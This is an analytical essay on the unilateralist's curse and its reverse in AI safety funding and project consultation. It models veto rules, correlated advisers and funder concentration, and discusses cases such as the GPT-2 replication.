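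By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Few outsiders could have known how many copies existed. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they involved proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. An adviser at OpenAI could tell a newcomer that other groups had the same model and were holding it back, which is a reason for caution. But when several groups have the model, one person's caution is less effective. In the example from Bostrom and colleagues, where five people can each launch a harmful project, persuading one of them to stop lowers the chance of a launch only from 58% to 50%.

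It is also doubtful that releasing the full model sooner would have done much harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, and survey respondents found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next largest model's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). The company could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, whose activity is hard to observe. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. But OpenAI saw only talk of misuse on public forums, mostly from people with little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute that talk to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's public warning had drawn the attention of people who might misuse the model.

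In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark acknowledged that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when those risks will arrive and how severe they will be. By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

None of this refutes Shlegeris's argument, which depends on whether the example influenced later developers, not on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. There is some evidence that it did influence them. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly withheld models, or parts of them, over the following year because of possible risks. But no one can isolate the influence of one student's decision, which mattered less to those companies than their own lawyers and press officers did. An expectation of such caution is also fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that when Stability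 AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion gradually in 2022, someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage.

Consultation could also have deprived other researchers of a useful resource if the Brown pair had deferred to an adviser who opposed the whole project. The pair published the collection of web text behind their model, and people have since downloaded that collection more than 4 million times, according to *AI's Robin Hood*, Brook's (2025) profile of Gokaslan. A better adviser might have suggested publishing the text at once and the model later.

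### A dropped project with no public record

The Nonlinear Fund supports new AI safety projects. In a forum discussion about how it would avoid doing harm, one of its founders described consulting experts about a planned project. Many liked the idea, but some were worried. The founder did not find their reasons convincing, but dropped the project anyway because the experts had more experience in the area. A reader welcomed this as a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse.

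The account does not name the project or the experts, or explain what worried them. Their concern may have been a serious hazard that the founder failed to grasp, perhaps because the experts could not describe it fully. They may equally have had a vague dislike of the idea, or remembered a failed project that only looked similar. The founder deferred to the experts, but that does not show whether they were right.

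Even with equally skilled advisers, the chance that a dropped project was harmful depends on how common harmful proposals are. As an invented example, suppose advisers raise serious worries about 80% of harmful projects and 30% of good ones, and founders drop every project the advisers worry about. If 20 of every 100 proposals are harmful, the advisers stop 16 harmful projects and 24 good ones, so a dropped project was more likely good than harmful. If 50 are harmful, they stop 40 harmful projects and 15 good ones, so a dropped project was probably harmful. To judge the Nonlinear decision, an outsider would need to know how often such projects do harm and how often these experts object to good ones, and nobody recorded either.

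A dropped project leaves no results to compare with the advisers' fears. Leahy's decision is easier to assess because other people went ahead with nearly the same project, and the Brown release showed roughly what would have happened if he had published a working model. The Nonlinear project has no known counterpart, and a later one would help only if someone could recognise it as the same idea.

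Advisers have a hard time learning from their mistakes. They may eventually see the damage from a harmful project they wrongly approved, but when they wrongly stop a good one, no harm follows, and they can easily take that as proof that their warning worked.

Advisers sometimes have to keep their reasons secret. They can't publish the missing step of a dangerous method, betray another group's plans or circulate an official's private complaint, and it's hard to air doubts about a founder's competence in public without being cruel. But secrecy can also hide weak reasons. A founder who hears only that "there are concerns" can't tell whether the adviser is guarding a secret or has barely thought about the question. Other experts can't correct the adviser's reasoning either, and if several advisers repeat one person's worry, the founder may mistake it for several independent ones.

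Even in Leahy's case, outsiders can judge only part of what he was told. Shlegeris's argument about precedent is public, so anyone can decide whether it was a good reason to hold back a weak model. Clark's briefing was private, and outsiders know little about it beyond the reference to Crimea and Leahy's remark that he had learned something about how governments and intelligence agencies work.

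## How many objections should stop a project?

If a single objection is enough to stop a project, the most pessimistic adviser decides whether it happens. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues describe such cases as equivalent to the unilateralist's curse, "with merely the sign reversed". Their example comes from Norse mythology, where the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. A treaty that every signatory must ratify has the same weakness.

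Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity therefore applies to advisers as well as founders. An adviser's veto only changes the outcome if everyone else approves, so before using it, the adviser should ask whether the project would still look bad if everyone else had approved. The thresholds for action that Bostrom and colleagues calculated also change sign for vetoes. In a group of four, someone who can start a project alone should do so only if they estimate its value at above about 1, while someone who can veto it should do so only if their estimate is below about −1. The 80,000 Hours article warns founders about their optimism, but it doesn't tell advisers to discount their pessimism.

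William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, called this problem the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), and credited the idea to the grantmaker Nick Beckstead. MacAskill had seen founders ask for feedback, hear one strong objection and feel that going ahead would be irresponsible, even when they should have done so. At worst, people cited the unilateralist's curse as a reason why organisations in the movement shouldn't compete at all.

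MacAskill thought the movement was generally too cautious and was managing the risk of harm "pretty well". He gave no examples or figures to support this. In the same post he praised the founder of FTX, which collapsed six months later. No panel of advisers had reviewed FTX, so its collapse is little evidence of whether advisers block too many projects, but it is a reason not to rely on his impression of how well the movement was handling risk.

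Writers on LessWrong have borrowed the term "heckler's veto", which originally meant silencing a speaker by shouting them down. In their example, several people check forum posts for dangerous information before publication. If any one of them can block a post, the most nervous reviewer in effect sets the forum's policy. The reviewers can avoid this by voting, and they still see drafts first.

### Five advisers and one plan

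Suppose a founder shows a plan to five advisers. As before, each adviser's estimate is the project's true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. A good project has a value of +1 and a harmful one has a value of −1, and an adviser objects if their estimate is below zero. Each adviser therefore objects to 84% of harmful projects and 16% of good ones.

If p is the chance that one adviser objects, the chance that at least m out of n advisers object is:

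P(at least m objections) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = m to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. When one objection is enough to stop a good project, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.8413^5, or 57.8%.

| Objections needed to stop a project | Good projects wrongly stopped | Harmful projects wrongly started |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% |
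| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The bottom row shows the original curse, because a project that only five objections can stop needs just one supporter. The top row shows the bureaucrat's curse, because one objection is enough to stop a project. Moving from a three-objection rule to a two-objection rule lets through about one-eleventh as many harmful projects but stops nearly six times as many good ones. Moving from two objections to one stops about 3 more of every 1,000 harmful projects and about 400 more of every 1,000 good ones.

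Letting a single objection stop a project also blocks more good projects as the founder consults more people. With ten advisers, at least one would object to a good project 82% of the time. 80,000 Hours tells founders to gather many views, which is good advice only if the number of objections needed to stop a project rises too. The rule blocks modestly good projects most often. If a project is worth only +0.1, at least one of five advisers will object 95% of the time.

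### When is a stricter rule worth it?

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations. They compared two ways of arranging people who all make mistakes. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project independently, as firms do in a market. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so any one person can stop it.

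*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a polyarchy, in which either of two people can approve a project, with a hierarchy, in which both must. If each person approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy approves it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². With the error rates above, the polyarchy starts 97% of good projects and 29% of harmful ones, while the hierarchy starts 71% and 2.5%. A founder faces a polyarchy when money from either of two funders is enough, and a hierarchy when both must agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, is close to a polyarchy. According to Larks, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the fund will support an application that any one evaluator really likes, unless the others can talk that evaluator out of it.

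In the discussion paper that preceded their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out that the two systems lead to different decisions only when one person approves a project and the other objects. The choice between the systems therefore depends on whether such projects are worth doing on average.

The same reasoning works for five advisers. The two-objection and three-objection rules differ only over projects that get exactly two objections, which happens to 15% of good projects and 2.8% of harmful ones, a ratio of about 5.3 to 1. If a fifth of all proposals are harmful, good proposals are also four times as common, so about 21 good projects get exactly two objections for every harmful one (4 × 5.3). Stopping them all is worthwhile only if a harmful project does more than about 21 times as much damage as a good one does good. For a single objection to be enough, the damage has to be about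 600 times the good.

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, the best rule is to stop a project when at least three people, a majority, object. Among projects with exactly three objections, 57% are harmful.

A ratio of 21 is far too high for most projects. A reading group or a software tool that fails will waste some money and perhaps embarrass a few people. But MacAskill notes that a project meant to do good can do almost unlimited harm, whereas a company that fails can usually do no worse than go bankrupt. Publishing a method for making a weapon could easily do more than 21 times as much damage as an ordinary safety paper does good. (For this comparison, the values of +1 and −1 describe only how easily advisers can recognise a project as good or harmful. If the harm were also 21 times as obvious, every adviser would notice it.)

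The right number of objections also depends on the share of proposals that are harmful and on what happens if nobody acts. If half the proposals are harmful, the ratio needed for a two-objection rule falls from 21 to 5.3. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe unless safety work succeeds will count each good project that advisers stop as a greater loss, and should require more objections.

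*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many approvals a committee of any size should require to accept a project. If members are as likely to reject any given good project as to approve any given bad one, a majority is best when accepting every proposal unchecked would gain nothing on average. A worse mix of proposals calls for more approvals. The best rule moves closer to a majority as the committee grows or its members' judgement improves.

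The example with a ratio of 5.3 shows why committee size matters. Each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 5.3, and each objection divides them by the same amount:

Odds that the project is good = starting odds × 5.3^(approvals − objections)

Whether to stop a project should depend on the margin between approvals and objections rather than the share of advisers who object. Suppose a fifth of proposals are harmful, and a harmful project would do 50 times as much harm as a good one would do good. Then one objection should stop a project if the founder asked three advisers, two if they asked five, and seven if they asked fifteen. A "significant minority" would therefore be 33%, 40% or 47%, depending on how many people the founder asked.

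Advisers may also change their standards when the rule changes, which the table leaves out. In the Sah and Stiglitz discussion paper, each firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its decision and that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it sets a higher standard. With fixed standards, a worse mix of projects favours the hierarchy, but in one example where both systems could adjust their standards, the polyarchy did better when fewer than half the projects were good.

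Research on juries points to a similar problem with vetoes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent person, according to *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024). A juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who realizes this may take the others' votes as evidence of guilt and vote to convict too. Advisers who know that one objection will stop a project might likewise keep quiet about real doubts, and more harmful projects would then go ahead than the 0.01% in the table. This would happen only if advisers thought strategically about one another, which they may not do when a founder emails them separately.

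### Harmful or merely unimpressive?

The table counts any estimate below zero as an objection, however slight, but 80,000 Hours tells founders to weigh other people's views by how confident those people are and how much they think is at stake.

Suppose one objection still stops a project, but advisers object only when their estimate is below −1. Each adviser now objects to 2.3% of good projects instead of 16%, and to half of the harmful ones instead of 84%. With five advisers, this rule stops 10.9% of good projects and lets 3.1% of harmful ones through. More than four-fifths of the good projects that the original one-objection rule would have stopped can now go ahead.

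A majority vote on ordinary objections still does better in this example, because it lets through the same 3.1% of harmful projects and stops only 3.1% of good ones. But counting only serious objections works well for catching projects that are much worse than −1. Five advisers using this stricter standard would miss a project with a true value of −2 about once in 10,000 times.

Advisers can also blur the distinction in the other direction, by objecting to any project that doesn't impress them. Suppose a project impresses them only if they estimate it at above +1. Half of them will then object to a typical good project. A one-objection rule would stop 97% of such projects, a two-objection rule 81%, and even a majority rule would stop half. Changing the number of objections required can't fix this, because the advisers are objecting to the wrong thing.

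One solution is to ask advisers separately how they would vote on the project and whether they would veto it. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Bouton and colleagues, 2018) argues that a unanimity rule is worse than a majority rule with a veto when members sometimes have private reasons to dislike an option. An adviser could then vote against a dull project without stopping it, and save the veto for a dangerous one. This works only if advisers are honest about whether they object because a project is dull or because it is dangerous.

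### Advisers who make the same mistakes

So far, we have assumed that advisers make errors independently. But advisers in a small field may have read the same essays, trained under the same people and heard the same story about a failed campaign. If so, they will tend to be wrong about the same projects.

Let r be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If each error has a variance of 1, the average of n advisers' errors has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent errors has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

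Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, five advisers count as about 1.7 independent ones. A hundred would count as just under 2, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low". The average of five independent estimates would have the wrong sign about 1% of the time. With r = 0.5, that rises to about 10%, not much better than the 16% for a single adviser.

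The effect on veto rules is less obvious. With r = 0.5, the first three rows of the table become:

| Objections needed to stop a project | Good projects wrongly stopped | Harmful projects wrongly started |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |

A single veto now stops fewer good projects, because the advisers tend to raise false alarms about the same ones. But it lets through about 150 times as many harmful projects, and the majority rule makes more than three times as many errors of each kind. If the advisers' errors were identical, every rule would perform the same as one adviser, stopping 16% of good projects and letting through 16% of harmful ones.

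Several objections from people in the same circle deserve less weight than several from independent advisers. If advisers are independent and a fifth of proposals are harmful, a project with exactly three objections out of five is more likely harmful than good. With r = 0.5, it is more than twice as likely to be good as harmful. But approvals from the same circle also deserve less weight, so a lone objection matters more than it would among independent advisers. With r = 0.5, stopping at two objections is better than stopping at three if a harmful project does at least about 7 times as much damage as a good one does good, instead of 21. A single objection becomes enough to stop a project at a ratio of about 25, instead of 600. If a project could be very harmful, a founder whose friends nearly all approve should therefore be less reassured than if the same number of independent advisers had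 approved.

The value of r among AI safety advisers is uncertain. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collected figures from other fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

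These figures are correlations between people's estimates, but the formula needs the correlation between their errors. Experts also agree when they are right. In the example with five independent advisers and a fifth of proposals harmful, the advisers' estimates would have a correlation of about 0.39 even though their errors are uncorrelated. The published figures therefore exaggerate the problem, though some of it would probably remain after correcting for this.

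Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. The most important factor is how closely related the experts' pieces of information are, and it also matters whether they give each piece the same weight. A founder should therefore look for advisers who know different things, not just people with different employers. Broomell and Budescu cite a result by Hogarth that adding an expert who disagrees more with the group can be better than adding the most accurate one available.

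With r = 0.5, a sixth adviser from the same circle raises the effective number only from 1.67 to 1.71. An equally skilled outsider with independent errors raises it to 2.67, if the founder gives the outsider's view the right weight. Even if the outsider's errors had twice the variance, the outsider would add about ten times as much as the sixth insider. Someone who has run public health campaigns but knows little about AI may therefore be a more useful sixth adviser on a video series than another AI safety researcher.

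Counting votes can't correct a bias that all the advisers share. Suppose the five advisers' errors are independent, as before, but each adviser is also too pessimistic by half the size of a typical error. A majority rule would then stop 17% of good projects instead of 3%. Such a bias is plausible because, as MacAskill observes, people criticise those who act and make mistakes but rarely criticise anyone for failing to found an organisation. Advisers therefore risk more blame for approving a project that does harm than for stopping one that would have succeeded.

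The consultation norm can itself raise r. A commenter under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argued that pooled judgement needs people who seriously consider that the group is wrong, but someone worried about the curse will be tempted to discourage that. The commenter proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the 80,000 Hours distinction between impressions and all-considered views. Discussion before the count shrinks everyone's errors if it spreads information, but if it mainly spreads the opinion of the most respected person in the room, the founder ends up counting that opinion several times.

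### Is the "significant minority" rule a good one?

The 80,000 Hours rule is milder than it first appears, because it counts only people who expect "a significant negative impact" and requires more than one of them. If that means at least two of five independent advisers must estimate a project's value below −1, the rule stops only 0.5% of good projects. It lets through 19% of projects worth −1, but only 0.28% of those worth −2. That makes it a reasonable way to prevent serious harm while blocking few good projects.

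The same two-out-of-five rule does far worse if advisers object whenever they have a slight doubt or are unimpressed, so founders should ask objectors how much harm they expect and why. The vague wording about how many objections are needed does less damage than vagueness about what counts as an objection.

There is also a good argument for a stricter rule than a majority when several founders could do the same thing. Suppose four of them each want to publish a dangerous method, and each consults a separate panel of five independent advisers. Under a majority rule, each panel has a 3.1% chance of letting a harmful publication through, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 12%. If two objections are enough to stop publication, that chance falls to 1.1%. Like the curse, this argument applies much less to a new research group.

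An objection may be an argument, but the arithmetic treats it only as a vote. The point about precedent that changed Connor Leahy's mind would have counted as one objection in a tally. An objection based on one adviser's knowledge of another team's plans should, if the founder can check the claim, outweigh any number of approvals from people who didn't know of those plans. Four objections that rest on the same factual mistake should count for nothing once the founder has corrected it.

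A founder can also change a project's value, which the model treats as fixed. If an adviser points out that one paragraph of a report would help an attacker, the founder can delete it, turning a harmful project into a good one. Stopping the project would waste the advice. Only objections that remain after the founder has revised the plan should count towards the limit. The 80,000 Hours rule mostly allows for this, since the count comes after discussion, but it mentions only agreeing on the project's value, not changing the project.

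The model also overstates how well consultation works because founders usually choose their own advisers. Suppose a founder with a harmful project asks ten people and counts only the five most favourable replies. The project goes ahead 6% of the time instead of 0.28% under the two-objection rule, and 20% instead of 3.1% under a majority rule. An honest founder can get much the same result by asking friends who tend to like the same ideas, or by asking more people until the replies improve.

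## When does advice become permission?

An AI safety founder can choose sympathetic advisers but has no say in who controls the field's money and jobs. Many of the people they would consult also make grants, hire staff, write references and advise one another. If these people think poorly of a project, the founder can lose money and reputation, even if none of them means to stop it.

Suppose a founder wants to make videos about extinction risk, and an experienced campaigner says they would probably backfire. The founder disagrees and applies for a grant. The grantmaker, who knows little about video, asks the same campaigner and gets the same answer. A second funder hears that the first one declined and gives the application less time. A year later the founder applies for a job, and the employer remembers the story. Nobody gave an order, and each person behaved fairly reasonably, but the campaigner's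 opinion has influenced three decisions. The campaigner has become a gatekeeper, someone whose disapproval is enough in practice to stop a project, with or without formal authority.

Advice turns into permission gradually, as it becomes more expensive to go ahead without it.

### One person, several roles

Some of the people who spread the consultation norm have also helped to run or fund the field. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) named 17 "senior figures" in effective altruism, including Howie Lempel, who co-wrote the 80,000 Hours article, and Max Dalton, who gave the 2018 talk. Everyone on the list had held a post at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or a senior post at Effective Ventures, which then housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dalton's fellow speaker, Jonas Vollmer, co-founded the funder Macroscopic. It plans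 to give about $100 million to AI safety in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest from summer 2026.

The overlap extends to research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That organisation's founder, Paul Christiano, went on to lead safety at the US government's AI standards centre and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the organisations they work with or are supposed to scrutinise.

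Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so the article is an example of the overlap it describes. It is also some evidence that people can criticise the field without losing their funding. The article's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith. Academics also marry each other and review their friends' work, but if a head of department dislikes a project, the academic can often apply to several unconnected funders. AI safety founders have had fewer of those.

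### How much of the money comes from one funder?

Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters of the AI safety money that *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
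| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Coefficient's share of all listed funding | about 73% | about 56% |

These shares are rough. Many of the figures are estimates, some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another, and Coefficient makes some grants that it doesn't publish. Longview's figure for 2026 comes from doubling what it reported for the first half of the year. Transformer gives a much lower total for Coefficient, more than $205 million from January 2024 until shortly after the funder changed its name. The bulletin also counts grants from a second, broader Coefficient fund, which may explain part of the difference.

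Coefficient's share is falling because other funders are growing faster, not because it is giving less. Most of their growth comes from Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The bulletin lists no open application route for the foundation or Macroscopic, so a founder with an unsolicited idea may not be able to apply to either. A founder who wants to campaign against OpenAI could hardly count on the foundation for funding. Excluding the foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is about 65%.

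Anthropic could change this much more. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Some of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, and about half of all employees take part in donation matching (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). The company offered to match early hires' donations three to one.

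By late 2026, however, most of this money was still unavailable. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the following spring. Two months before the listing, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described a field still waiting for the money. Redwood Research, a well-known safety group, was running on a $36 million grant.

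Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a charitable fund if stockholders approve. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effects of AI on workers as its main example of what the fund might address, and says that Anthropic's safety research will mostly stay inside the company. The fund will not use its shares for lobbying, which seems to rule out campaigns for new AI laws.

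New donors will give founders more independent chances of funding only if those donors make their own decisions. In May 2026 a Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that most of this money depended on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. If ten donors follow the same adviser's recommendations, a founder has only one chance of a grant, and any mistake the adviser makes will affect all ten donors.

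Coefficient increasingly designs projects itself and then looks for founders to run them. It closed one open call for proposals because this work takes so much staff time. The founders it recruits have approval and money from the start, while founders with their own ideas compete for the staff's remaining attention.

### Authority, deference and persuasion

MacAskill distinguishes three reasons someone might do what another person wants. They might obey because the other person could and would punish them for refusing, as a boss might cut an employee's pay (authority). They might trust the other person's judgement (deference), or they might find the reasons convincing (persuasion). MacAskill very rarely saw people in effective altruism follow orders without broadly understanding and agreeing with the reasons. He found deference fairly common, for example when people chose a field because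 better-informed people thought it important. He wanted more persuasion and less deference, but accepted that people can't check everything for themselves.

These categories leave out a founder who drops a project for fear of losing a future grant. The founder has received no order, distrusts the adviser's judgement and finds the reasons weak. MacAskill's definition of authority requires someone who would penalise the founder, but a founder may give in just from believing that someone might. An adviser with no intention of punishing anyone may think the founder simply agreed.

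Experienced people can easily miss how much authority newcomers think they have. One commenter under MacAskill's post admitted to being slow to realise that newcomers saw what had recently been a loose group of uncertain students as "a powerful established authority". MacAskill describes the movement as a "do-ocracy", in which people who want something done should do it, while taking care not to damage other people's work. But he thinks people are sometimes afraid of unilateralism, "even in cases where that fear doesn't make sense". They may leave something undone because they feel they aren't "allowed" to do it, or because they assume someone else is responsible.

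Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, described a similar experience on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had noticed that computing power was very important to AI and that nobody in the field seemed to be working on it. He first concluded that he must be wrong, since so many smart people would surely have it covered, but they didn't. Such caution makes sense before publishing a dangerous discovery, but a few months of work on a bad research topic would do little harm.

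MacAskill gives two examples of people who went ahead and got support. Emma Abele and James Aung thought the Centre for Effective Altruism was doing a poor job with some student groups, so they set up a competing project, which Open Philanthropy funded. Probably Good, a careers service whose founders thought 80,000 Hours lacked something important, got money from Open Philanthropy and encouragement from 80,000 Hours. Senior people in the movement clearly don't suppress every rival, although both projects got money from the same funder.

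His post is mainly about whether effective altruism should become more centralised. The main arguments in favour are that a central body could deal better with people who behave badly, and that a centralised movement can decentralise later more easily than a decentralised one can centralise. But he worries that the views of a few early thinkers could become fixed, values competition between organisations, and doubts that anyone could centralise the movement successfully. He leans towards decentralisation but is very unsure, because a centralised movement would have fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

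MacAskill thought the movement had "the worst of both worlds" because many people believed it was more centralised than it was. Founders who believe this can end up waiting for permission that it is nobody's job to give.

### Does a new project need a senior person's support?

Readers disagreed with MacAskill's description. One was Michael Plant, the director of the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that compares charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. Plant agreed that nobody stops people from starting projects but wrote, citing his own experience, that it is "very hard to get traction or funding" without "buy-in" from one of the listed senior figures.

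Ben West replied that the claim seemed clearly false if taken at face value. West was on MacAskill's list and was running the Centre for Effective Altruism at the time (*Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director*, 2023). West doubted that many of the movement's more than 650 local group organisers had ever met the people on the list, and West hadn't met all of them either.

Plant then narrowed the claim to genuinely new projects, rather than another local group similar to existing ones. Plant also cited MacAskill's statement that a large movement-building project, costing $1 million a year or more, probably needed money from Open Philanthropy. MacAskill had estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about 70% of all money for movement building, which is a separate category from AI safety.

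West is right about cheap and familiar work, which is most of what people in the movement start. A student starting a reading group, for example, needs only a room and some readers. Plant is right about projects that are both new and expensive, because they need a large funder but have no track record to show. Unlike an essay or a small software tool, many AI safety organisations belong in that group, because researchers' salaries and computing power cost a lot.

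Part of the disagreement was about what power means. West argued that even the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism couldn't force a local organiser to change the font on a poster. An organiser of the Boston group replied that if West emailed to demand that the group serve potatoes at its next meeting, the organiser would just be confused. But if the centre's staff wrote guidance on food for meetings, and people the organiser trusted then recommended potatoes, the group might well serve them. The organiser suggested measuring power by how likely a person is to be able to change something important, and by how much. By that measure, Open Philanthropy had a great deal of power. West replied that the Boston group could still refuse the potatoes, so it didn't need anyone's support.

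A founder can nearly always refuse advice, as West says, but the organiser's measure also includes projects that people quietly change or drop. In March 2022, in *Ben_West's Quick takes*, West described fairly frequent conversations with people excited about starting a project. Within a few minutes, West could convince them that they would learn more by working for someone else. That may be good career advice, and it is persuasion rather than a threat, but it doesn't concern harm. Someone who gives up a plan in minutes may be swayed partly by who is speaking.

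Plant's claim about money may also be too strong. The donor Luke Ding commented that funding data MacAskill had recommended left out a lot, since Ding's own donations were more than three times the total recorded for "other donors". Ding thought a new million-dollar project could probably raise money without the largest funder if its expected impact was exceptional, although partly at the expense of existing projects.

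There is good evidence that well-connected people hold several roles, but the evidence that this stops worthwhile projects is mostly personal testimony. People whose projects failed to get funding are not neutral about this, and neither are senior people about how freely others can ignore their advice.

### Who is deterred?

80,000 Hours admits in its article that the people who least need its warning are the most likely to heed it. Cautious founders ask widely, take objections seriously and may drop a good project, while the overconfident founders the warning is meant for are more likely to decide that it applies to someone else.

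Newcomers without contacts may want advice but have nobody to give it. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer that dealing with people he already knows is much easier. When a stranger applies, his reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you." An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken to about 1,400 people lists founders among the people AI safety most needs, and "good judgement" among the qualities founders should be able to demonstrate. A reader asked how anyone not already well known in the movement could do that without spending years building a reputation.

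Experienced people often don't reply because they lack time, not because they disapprove. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, even existing grantees who perform well may have to wait because Coefficient has too few staff to reassess them. One commenter messaged a couple of people to ask whether it was worth applying for a job at Coefficient, hoping for a quick yes or no, and heard nothing. A newcomer with a project to propose can't tell whether silence means "no" or "too busy". Connor Leahy used an inadvisable method to get an answer, publicly announcing a release date for his copy of GPT-2.

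An invented example shows how this changes the mix of projects. Of 100 founders, 80 have good projects and 20 have harmful ones, and they fall into three groups:

- Fifty are cautious and have contacts. They have 45 good projects and 5 harmful ones, and they do what their advisers say.
- Thirty are confident. They have 21 good projects and 9 harmful ones, and they go ahead whatever anyone says.
- Twenty are newcomers with nobody to ask. They have 14 good projects and 6 harmful ones, and half of each kind give up.

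Each founder who consults asks five independent advisers, who make errors at the same rates as before.

| What founders do | Good projects started | Harmful projects started | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes ahead | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Cautious founders stop at two objections | 65 | 12 | 16% |
| Cautious founders stop at one objection | 47 | 12 | 20% |
| All 100 founders consult and stop at two objections | 66 | under 1 | 0.1% |

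The third row shows what happens when advice becomes permission. Cautious founders who think any one unhappy adviser could cost them a grant will abandon a project after a single objection. Compared with the second row, this loses another 18 good projects and prevents almost no extra harm, because the remaining harmful projects come from people who never listened or had no one to ask. The harmful share returns to its starting level, with 33 fewer good projects than at the start.

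In the last row, about as many good projects start as in the second row, but hardly any harmful ones do. Getting confident founders and newcomers to consult therefore does far more good than making cautious founders stricter. But a founder who expects to lose a grant over a bad answer has a reason not to ask.

The result depends on the assumption that cautious founders have fewer harmful projects to begin with. If a fifth of the projects in every group were harmful, even the stricter rule would reduce the harmful share, which would fall to 11% with two objections and 14% with one. Cautious people probably plan more carefully, but nobody has measured the difference among AI safety founders.

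Confident founders also need money, so letting advisers' opinions influence grants can stop some projects that advice alone can't. This works best against projects with large budgets, such as a new research group. It does little to stop someone from publishing a dangerous method, which costs almost nothing, even though the unilateralist's curse is strongest in such cases.

### What advisers and funders may refuse

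Advisers have no duty to help a project they think is harmful. They would be wrong to write a warm reference for a founder they distrust, and they should answer honestly when a grantmaker asks for their opinion. Going ahead against advice could have no consequences only if advisers hid what they think.

Coefficient published 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, but its staff and money are limited, so it will always turn down some good applicants. A founder who doesn't get a grant is usually no worse off than before applying. A refusal is harder on an organisation that depends on a funder to renew its grant, because it may have to dismiss staff.

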